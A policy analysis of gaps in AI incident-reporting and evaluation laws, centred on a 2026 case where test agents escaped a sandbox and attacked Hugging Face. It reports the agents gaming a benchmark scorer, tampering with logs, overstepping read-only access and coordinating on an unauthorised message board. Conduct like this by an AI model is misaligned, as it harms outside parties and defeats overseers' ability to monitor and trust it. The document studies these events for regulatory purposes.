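# Partial coverage in AI incident reporting and safety evaluation, and whether it shifts activity out of view

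## What partial coverage is and how it could change behaviour

Partial coverage means that a safety duty applies to some ways of carrying out an activity but not others. In artificial intelligence, the main duties are to test models for dangers and to report incidents. Lawmakers and companies have mostly attached these duties to particular ways of running a model, above all releasing it to customers. The same model may also run inside the company that built it, or on the computer of someone who downloaded it, where the duties may be lighter or missing. Partial coverage could make AI safer overall, but it could also push some of the dangerous activity to places where nobody has to test or report anything. The official record would then improve faster than actual safety.

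### Evaluations and incident reports

A safety evaluation tests a model for abilities or tendencies that might cause harm. Testers might check whether it can help a novice write malicious software, or whether it obeys its operators when it has a chance not to. Usually the developer runs the tests, sometimes with outside specialists or a government institute. The results go to the managers who decide whether to release the model. A shortened version is often published, and some results go to a regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and document adversarial testing, in which testers play the attacker.

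An incident report is made after the event. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) define an incident as any event that harmed people, property or the environment, or that could have done so but did not (a near miss). They offer this as a working definition and found no agreed one as of July 2025. Reports may come from developers, employees, users or victims, and may go to a regulator, an agency with no power to punish, the company itself or a public database. In the EU, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is the Commission's AI supervisor, and where appropriate to national authorities.

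The party that has to report an incident isn't always the first to know about it. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81% of consumers who had trouble with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. If AI users behave the same way, a firm that resells a model will often hear of a problem before the developer does.

### Channels and triggers

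A channel is a way of running or reaching an AI system. One model can be available through all of these at once:

- internal use, in which the developer's own staff run the model for research, testing or operations;
- a consumer app, such as a chatbot on a website;
- a programming interface, through which other companies' software sends requests to the developer's servers;
- a cloud reseller, which offers the model to its own customers;
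- downloaded weights, the numerical parameters of an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run on their own machines.

The law firm Freshfields reproduces an even more detailed list of channels from the Commission's guidelines, including software libraries, physical copies and copies on a customer's own infrastructure. Who can monitor use depends on the channel. A developer can log what passes through its own servers, but a person who runs downloaded weights at home does not have to show the logs to anyone.

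A channel is covered if a given duty applies to it, and uncovered otherwise. A duty's trigger is the condition that makes it apply. Release is a common trigger. For example, California's law on frontier models requires a developer to publish a report before it offers a new model to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). Another trigger is computing power. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so falls under the heavier duties, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Harm triggers most incident reports, and under some laws duties also depend on the developer's revenue. Because the triggers differ, the same channel can be covered for incident reports but not for evaluations.

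A coverage gap is activity that falls outside a duty but can cause the harm the duty is meant to prevent. Sometimes people disagree about whether a gap exists. The European Commission interprets the AI Act to mean that a developer has placed a model on the market if it uses the model internally for processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect people's rights. But the Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, and *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats how far the Act applies to internal use as an open question.

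### What a company or a user might do about it

Suppose a reporting or testing duty covers a consumer app but not internal use or downloads. The most discussed response is displacement, in which activity moves from a covered channel to an uncovered one because of the coverage. Both developers and users can move activity this way. A developer might keep a model in-house to avoid the tests that release would require. A fraudster banned from a hosted service might download an open-weight model and use it to continue the fraud.

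Relabelling changes how an activity is classified, so that the duty no longer applies, but leaves the activity where it is. Wei and Heim describe how American car makers answered unclear government requests for documents on safety defects by denying that the faults concerned safety. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same faults. In their other example, some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification rules, and companies then left breaches unreported even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. This could be relabelling, or the companies could have been reading a badly written exemption literally. Either way, states that closed the loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

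A company can also time its activity to avoid observation, without changing the channel or the label. Some American air monitors, for instance, record only one day in six, so a polluter who knows the schedule can emit more on the other days. Similarly, an AI developer could change a system between two assessments. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers can retrain and reconfigure internal systems continuously, since no customer depends on a stable version, while the rules mostly call for assessment at fixed points.

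Under-reporting is a breach of the reporting duty, in which an event the duty covers goes unreported, whereas partial coverage is a gap in the duty itself. False reporting is a related problem. *Herding Cats (2021)*, a statistical study of compliance reports in a large Chinese energy-efficiency programme, found evidence that firms had deliberately exaggerated their results. Audits and penalties may correct under-reporting but do nothing about activity that has lawfully moved outside the duty.

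All four responses are reactions to a rule, but a coverage gap can exist without any of them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release in March 2023. None of the AI laws mentioned above was then in force, so avoiding them cannot have been the reason for keeping the model internal. Developers use models internally before release because it is useful, and would presumably continue to do so if there were no laws on the subject. Reading the rule and finding activity outside it is enough to show a gap. Showing displacement is much harder, because it requires evidence that the activity would have stayed in the covered channel without the rule.

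Partial coverage may also improve practice outside its scope. A developer that must run an incident desk for its public products may find it cheaper to use the same desk for everything. A developer that tests a model before release also learns something about the copy its own staff use. According to UN-REDD's *Leakage*, a glossary entry from the United Nations programme on forest emissions, the spillover from a protected area can similarly be positive when good practice spreads beyond its borders. How much carries over in AI depends on how alike the public and internal versions of a model are. Kwon and Casper report that frontier companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. A developer would learn little about those models from testing the public model's refusals.

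### Measured and unmeasured tasks

Economists have a standard explanation for why pressure on one activity can damage another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and drill basic skills. A factory that pays by the piece has the same problem if it can count the pieces but can't easily judge their quality or how well workers look after the machines.

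In the model a principal (the employer) wants an agent (the worker) to spend effort on two tasks and can measure only the first. The principal chooses α₁, the reward per unit of measured performance. If the agent does some of both tasks, the best reward is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are how much the principal gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the agent's cost of further effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task grows more costly as the agent does more of it. In the denominator, r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ₁² is the noise in the measurement.

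If the agent is indifferent to risk, the denominator is 1 and the best reward equals the numerator, B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂). Suppose B₁ = 10 and B₂ = 8. If the tasks compete for the agent's time, with C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.5, the best reward is 10 − 4 = 6. The principal keeps the reward below 10 because each extra unit draws effort away from the unmeasured task. If work on one task makes the other easier, with C₁₂/C₂₂ = −0.5, the best reward is 10 + 4 = 14, and the principal should offer more than the measured task alone would justify.

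In the AI case, the regulator takes the place of the employer, the developer takes the place of the worker, and the tasks are safety work in the covered and uncovered channels. If the same few engineers must do both, a stricter duty on the public product will pull them away from internal safeguards. If they build one set of tests and monitors that serves both channels, the internal safeguards will improve too. Which effect occurs depends on the sign of C₁₂, which one can't learn by reading the statute.

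Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best contract sometimes doesn't reward the measured part of a job at all. The proof requires that the agent will do a fair amount of work without any incentive, and that the whole job is worthless if the unmeasured part isn't done. The second condition doesn't usually hold for safety, because a harm prevented in a consumer app remains prevented whatever happens in the developer's research department. The result is therefore not a case against partial safety duties.

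Safety work can also shift from one company to another. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer who builds a general model and a specialist who then adapts it for a particular use. Each pays a cost that rises with the square of the safety it adds, and they share revenue that rises with the final level of safety. To illustrate the simplest version of the model, suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 12, split evenly. The developer's cost is 1.5 times the square of what it adds, and the specialist's cost is the square of what it adds. Without regulation, the developer adds 2 and the specialist adds 3, for a total of 5. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist alone to ensure a final level of at least 4.5. The developer can add nothing, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference, and its profit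 rises from 24 to 27. The specialist complies because it still makes a profit, and the final level of safety falls from 5 to 4.5.

In the full model the two firms also bargain over the split, and Laufer and colleagues find that the effect holds across a wide range of settings. In a numerical example with three specialists, a floor on the developer alone raised safety slightly in every domain because each specialist built on the better base. The model is theoretical and has no data behind it, but it shows that partial coverage can have opposite effects depending on which end of the chain the rule covers.

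### The net effect

Whether displacement spoils a rule is a question of quantities. Let R be the fall in harm in the covered channel. Let d be the displacement rate, the rise in uncovered activity divided by the fall in covered activity that the duty caused. Let k be the harm that a unit of activity does in the uncovered channel, relative to a unit in the covered one. For every unit of activity that leaves the covered channel, d units turn up in the uncovered one and do k times the harm. The harm added there is R·d·k, and the net fall in harm is

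R − R·d·k = R(1 − d·k).

Suppose harm in the covered channel falls by 200 and 40% of the lost activity reappears elsewhere, so that d = 0.4. If the activity is equally harmful in both places, k = 1 and total harm falls by 200 × 0.6 = 120. If it does three times as much harm in the uncovered channel, d·k = 1.2 and total harm rises by 40. In both cases, an official who reads only the covered record will credit the rule with a fall of 200.

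| Displacement rate d | Relative harm k | Fall in the covered record | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 200 | falls by 120 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 200 | none |
| 0.4 | 3 | 200 | rises by 40 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 200 | falls by 140 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 200 | falls by 110 |

A rule breaks even when d·k = 1. If the uncovered channel is no more dangerous than the covered one, the rule still has some benefit unless all the activity moves there. The rule does net harm only if the activity is more dangerous in the uncovered channel, or if that channel gains more activity than the covered one loses.

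Climate economists use a similar ratio, called carbon leakage. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, defines it as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. Because this ratio measures emissions, which are the harm itself, it corresponds to d·k and not to d alone. Fowlie (2008), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, shows that d·k can in theory exceed 1. When the unregulated producers are the dirtier ones, a partial rule can leave total emissions higher than no rule would. In her simulation of California's electricity sector, however, a cap that exempted out-of-state producers still achieved about a third of the reductions of a complete cap, at more than twice the cost per ton.

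The formula treats all of R as the result of activity leaving the covered channel, but a duty may also make the remaining activity safer, which displaces nothing. If 150 of the 200 came from safer operation and only 50 from departures, then even with d = 0.4 and k = 3 the added harm would be 60, and total harm would fall by 140. The formula also leaves out changes in activity that was already in the uncovered channel. If a developer moves its safety engineers to the public product, its internal systems become riskier even if no users move, and if it extends its good procedures to those systems, they become safer. These changes have to be added to the calculation separately.

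For internal use of AI, even the direction of k is uncertain. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems with fewer safeguards and wider powers, such as permission to alter the company's code or start training runs, which suggests a high k. But the users are employees the company knows rather than anonymous strangers. The answer depends on which harm is in question. A terrorist's request for help is more likely to come through a public app, while damage to the developer's infrastructure is more likely to begin with internal use.

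### What makes displacement more or less likely

How much activity moves depends mostly on how easily the uncovered channel can replace the covered one. *Regulating Conglomerates* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a Chinese programme that pressed the largest industrial energy users to cut consumption. Conglomerates shifted 40% of the regulated firms' lost output to sister companies outside the programme, a rate comparable to the 0.4 in the example. Output shifted only to sister companies in the same narrowly defined industry. Unrelated competitors also expanded, but the 40% does not include their growth. For AI, the shift similarly depends on whether a downloaded model can do what the hosted one did. A user who needs the strongest model on the market may have no alternative, while one who wants a thousand plausible phishing emails probably has many.

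Whether a developer moves activity out of coverage depends partly on how burdensome the duty is compared with moving. A form that takes an afternoon is unlikely to make a developer give up a product launch, but a test that delays the launch by months might. In the Chinese case, the third option, using energy more efficiently, would have required expensive long-term investment, and Chen and colleagues found no improvement in efficiency. Displacement is not inevitable, however. Chen and colleagues cite research on French firms under the EU's emissions trading scheme whose energy savings did not spill over to unregulated firms.

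Fixed inspection dates and numerical thresholds make a rule easier to avoid, because people know in advance exactly when it applies. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so a company can plan to stop at 30%. Clear thresholds also have advantages. Wei and Heim warn that vague ones let companies avoid complying by arguing over what the words mean.

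Coverage also depends on who decides whether a case falls within the rules. When a model passes the EU's compute threshold, the developer may argue that it poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. Developers have more say under other provisions. Kwon and Casper found that, as of January 2026, providers under the EU's code of practice judged for themselves whether a model had changed enough to need a new assessment, and that the California and New York laws depended on whether a developer used a model "extensively" inside the company, without defining the word. A company with this discretion can avoid coverage by relabelling its activity instead of moving it, which takes very little effort and gives outsiders no move to observe.

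## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and the incident reporting laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.) California's incident reporting law had been in force for half a year, but state officials concluded that the breach fell below the law's threshold. Lawyers still disagree about whether EU law required a report. The case shows that a reporting law can fail to cover an attack on another company when the attack begins in a research test.

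### What happened and who disclosed it

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), OpenAI's researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. They escaped the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers, apparently without being instructed to.

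*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents found a universal cheat for the benchmark within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats. They also tried to tamper with logs during that time. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The San Francisco news site Mission Local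 reports that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* dates the start of the attack to 9 July. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruders and found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or software packages.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI told reporters that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. In late August, it published a technical report at the same time as the outside investigators published theirs.

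OpenAI set limits on the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues investigated the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. The public therefore has a fairly good account of what the agents did, but much less independent evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew and when. That matters for the reporting laws because California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident.

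### California's definition

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or disclose it within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general can sue for the penalty, but private citizens can't sue for noncompliance.

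An event is a critical safety incident if it falls into any of four categories:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that results in death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to two further conditions.

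The breach doesn't fit the category for weights, because the agents broke into another company's systems and, even if someone had copied OpenAI's weights in the process, nobody was hurt. It also doesn't fit the category for catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena put that threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, and the known losses at Hugging Face were small.

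Loss of control is the most natural description of the breach, because hundreds of agents left the environment OpenAI had placed them in and attacked a company that had no part in the test. But this category also requires a death or bodily injury, which an attack on a company's servers will rarely cause. If the legislature had left out the injury condition, OpenAI would have had little basis for arguing that the breach was not reportable.

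The remaining category, deception, is the only one that requires no actual harm. It applies only if three conditions are all met. The model must have used "deceptive techniques" against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. It must have done so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, found the deception element uncertain because nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents could have been using every available means to solve their task. The August investigation made the case for deception much stronger, because an agent that tampers with logs is trying to mislead whoever relies on them. A developer could still argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the company's controls or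 monitoring. That argument is weak if OpenAI's security staff also relied on the logs.

The evaluation element is probably met. KQED describes the law as excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running, but the wording that Arnold and Llerena quote excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, and there is no sign that it meant to find out whether the agents would deceive the company.

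Arnold and Llerena consider the catastrophic-risk element the hardest to satisfy. Greater skill at hacking makes future disasters more likely, but so do most improvements in AI, and a breach with limited losses falls far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. On the other hand, hundreds of agents coordinated for days against an outside target, which is arguably better evidence of danger than another high benchmark score. Under the statute, the developer makes this judgement first, within 15 days, about an event it may barely understand. Arnold and Llerena object that a law shouldn't require developers to judge how serious an event was before they file a report, because incident reports are supposed to produce the information needed for that judgement.

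The state read the law narrowly. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow spoke more than two weeks before Wijk and colleagues published their findings, so he couldn't have taken the published evidence of log tampering into account. The 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 5 August at the latest, before the hearing, because OpenAI knew by 21 July that its agents were responsible.

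Similar breaches by Anthropic's models would have been even harder to fit into the definition. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* attributes these incidents to a configuration error at a testing partner, which gave the models real internet access instead of a simulation. A model that has internet access by mistake can reach an outside organisation's servers without deceiving its developer. The victim may suffer the same intrusion, but the only category without a harm requirement would not apply because it requires that deception.

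New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 won't change this result because, as Arnold and Llerena note, both use California's definition. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), both laws shorten the deadline to 72 hours and take effect at the beginning of 2027, so neither was in force in July 2026. A shorter deadline helps only if an event is reportable, and Fischer and Presta, writing at the end of November, found that no known escape by AI agents had clearly met the definition.

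*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. The law is supposed to help by giving governments evidence of what is going wrong inside AI companies. Yet as the state reads the definition, the mandatory incident reports would not have covered the most prominent AI security failure of the law's first year. The law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but that duty is separate from incident reporting.

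### The EU definition and its deadlines

The EU AI Act defines a reportable event more broadly. Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, requires providers to do so "without undue delay" and to include possible corrective measures, in the wording reproduced in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. DLA Piper (2025) quote the definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

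- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show how they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines for "undue delay". It allows five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI has signed the whole code.

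| Law | Reportable event | Deadline | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours | In force from the beginning of 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same definition as California | 72 hours | In force from the beginning of 2027 |
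| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Without undue delay; under the Code of Practice, five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm | Commission able to fine since 2 August 2026 |

The maximum fines are also much larger in the EU. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the breach.

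Fischer and Presta say that the Hugging Face breach arguably falls outside even the broader definition, because it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. The words "directly or indirectly" leave some room to argue otherwise. If the agents had exposed personal data, for example, the Commission could point to data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. But the Commission would need evidence that data was exposed, and Fischer and Presta say that most of the reported attacks by runaway agents exposed none.

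The Commission has said in guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The guidance isn't binding, but the Code of Practice supports the same reading, because its five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches would be pointless if providers never had to report them. So a company that has signed the code would find it hard to argue that a breach of this kind isn't a serious incident, though it could still argue that the Act doesn't apply to the model.

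### The research exemption

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. As MLex (2026) explains, it is unclear what follows when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems.

The argument for exemption is that Article 55 applies to models on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the breach was an internal research model it had never released. OpenAI was also testing that model when the breach occurred, and Article 2(8) exempts such testing. On this view, the exercise was still a test even though it failed when the agents escaped. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already placed that model on the market, though OpenAI could reply that a copy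 running in a research test with its filters off is not the product customers use.

The Commission disagrees in part. One of its officials, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission also told MLex that internal use, such as the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

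The Commission's best support in the text is the exclusion of real-world testing. Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems, and its staff had not agreed to a test. But the phrase most naturally describes a company choosing to test a system in real conditions, and OpenAI had tried to avoid doing that. The official's reading fits the purpose of the Act better than its wording. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute defends a similar reading, arguing that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" whenever an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. A court might well agree, because otherwise the reporting duty would not cover the models that a developer considers too risky to release.

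Legal commentators haven't settled whether the EU AI Act required the Hugging Face breach to be reported. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers believe the exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

Even if the Commission is right, part of the gap remains. On the official's reading, the Act starts to apply when a model gets out and affects the EU market. If the same agents had escaped their sandboxes and moved through OpenAI's own research network but gone no further, OpenAI would have had no duty to tell anyone, even if only luck had prevented serious consequences. That failure of containment would still have been almost as informative as the actual breach.

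### What OpenAI filed in Brussels

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, according to Fischer and Presta. The filing doesn't show that OpenAI thought it had a duty to report. Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a company that faces large fines has good reason to file even if it is unsure whether it has to.

Constantin recounts an October Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and had sent both companies requests for information. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said publicly that the office had sent such requests to developers, but did not name the developers. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In early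 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the Commission might get round the research exemption by treating the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks from developing their models, as well as from selling them, so the Commission could ask whether OpenAI had taken proper precautions before the test began. That would avoid the argument over whether the breach was a serious incident, but the Commission would still face the argument over whether the Act covers an unreleased model.

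OpenAI filed another report, about an incident that had begun two months earlier. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of its agents used DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for software developers, as a message board, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026). The agents stored results there and left links, answers and hints for later agents. They were allowed to read the site but not post on it, and they found a way round the restriction, as The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports. Four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, uncovered the episode and attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents. Press reports give a higher figure, about 18,000 messages.

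OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, a day after the researchers' report became public, and called it a case of misalignment, meaning the agents had behaved in ways their developer did not intend. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks. The Commission then confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay or only when the story was about to come out.

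The wiki fits the definitions even less well than the Hugging Face breach does. TNW point out that nothing was stolen and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear whether any of the code's deadlines applied. California's deception category also fits poorly because it covers deception of the developer, and the agents here mainly deceived another website's security systems. Yet the wiki was arguably the more useful warning, because it showed agents setting up an unauthorised message board weeks before other OpenAI agents used one to coordinate an attack. If there had been a duty to report near misses, a regulator might have learned of this before July, provided OpenAI had recognised what was happening in time.

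### Disclosure without a clear duty

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from voluntary disclosure or from outsiders. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, lists the sources as the AI companies, the companies their agents breached, independent researchers, and government evaluators. The list does not include mandatory reports to a regulator.

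OpenAI named itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack, published a technical report and let outsiders question its account. But it did so after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and still wanted to know who was responsible, so staying silent would have been risky. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a developer does when its agents misbehave and no outsider notices.

Other cases are less encouraging. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to say publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall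 Street Journal* asked for comment. In July, KQED had warned that other developers' silence didn't mean they had nothing to disclose, which proved correct within months.

Another problem with voluntary disclosure, which Arnold and Llerena describe, is that a company that publishes the details of its failures attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. OpenAI's report led to hearings, investigations and months of bad press, and its competitors will have noticed. A clear duty to report would at least apply equally to candid and secretive companies.

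### Whether the laws moved any activity

The breach is strong evidence of a coverage gap in the American laws. An internal test caused the kind of harm that incident reporting is meant to reveal, and the state says its law did not require a report. Whether EU law has such a gap is disputed. The case also has some bearing on k, the relative harm of activity in the uncovered channel, because OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its public products normally have. One breach isn't enough to estimate k, but it shows that internal tests can endanger people outside the company that runs them.

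Evidence of displacement would have to show that OpenAI ran these tests internally, or kept the stronger model unreleased, because of the reporting laws. Nobody in these accounts claims that it did. OpenAI had an obvious reason to run the test in-house. It wanted to know how well its models could hack before customers got them, and it could not realistically find out by removing the filters from ChatGPT.

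California's reporting duty is also too light to give a company much reason to rearrange its research to avoid it. Arnold and Llerena say the existing laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. Companies have a stronger motive to avoid reporting in the EU, where fines are larger and a report can lead to an investigation. Uuk and other experts warn that companies should not use the research exemption to evade the Act, but their warning is not evidence that OpenAI did so in July.

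The suspicion also can't be tested against a baseline, because SB 53 had been in force for only six months and no outsider has a count of risky internal tests before and after it took effect. If the number rose in 2026, stronger models and greater demand for safety testing would explain much of the increase. Evaluation duties may themselves have increased testing, and so the chance of an escape, without causing any developer to move activity out of a covered channel.

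Since the breach, OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of models under training or evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That position doesn't suggest the company was relying on the gap. But OpenAI had little to lose by making the request once the breach was public, and the request isn't evidence of how the company chose where to run its tests before July.

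## Safety evaluations tied to release, and models used inside the developer

California's incident reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face breach because of how it defines an incident. Evaluation duties leave out internal use because most of them start when a developer offers a model to outsiders. By then, the developer's own staff may have been using the model for weeks or months.

### The time before release

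If a developer is already using an AI model internally, a test just before release comes too late to prevent theft of the model, misuse by an employee, or the model pursuing an unintended goal while it works on the company's own systems. Any of these could harm people who never use the model. Testing before sale makes sense when the buyer is the person at risk. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, gives the examples of crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys.

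Internal use also goes well beyond testing. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and that OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power used to write AI code had risen a hundredfold in six months. A model that does this work needs access to the company's code and training systems. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that this access would let a misbehaving model, or an employee with bad intentions, sabotage safety research, tamper with the training of later models or copy the weights out of the company.

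Outsiders know the length of the internal period before release for only a few models. Delaney and colleagues think the period has shortened since GPT-4's six months, but their three-week figure for GPT-5 is only the time METR had access before the launch. OpenAI's staff may have had the model for much longer. The dates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, are firmer, because Anthropic gave one of them in the model's system card (the document that describes a model and its test results). Anthropic used an early version internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, six weeks later.

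Other models may never reach the public. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily withdrawn an unreleased model, until then known for its skill at mathematics, from use by its own staff. Among other incidents, the model had hacked its way onto the internet and posted its benchmark results on the code-sharing site GitHub, despite an instruction to keep them private. Transformer calculates that this happened at least ten weeks before the disclosure. The model was therefore already running inside OpenAI by then, and at the time of the disclosure it still had not triggered any duty that depends on release.

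### Three gaps in the laws

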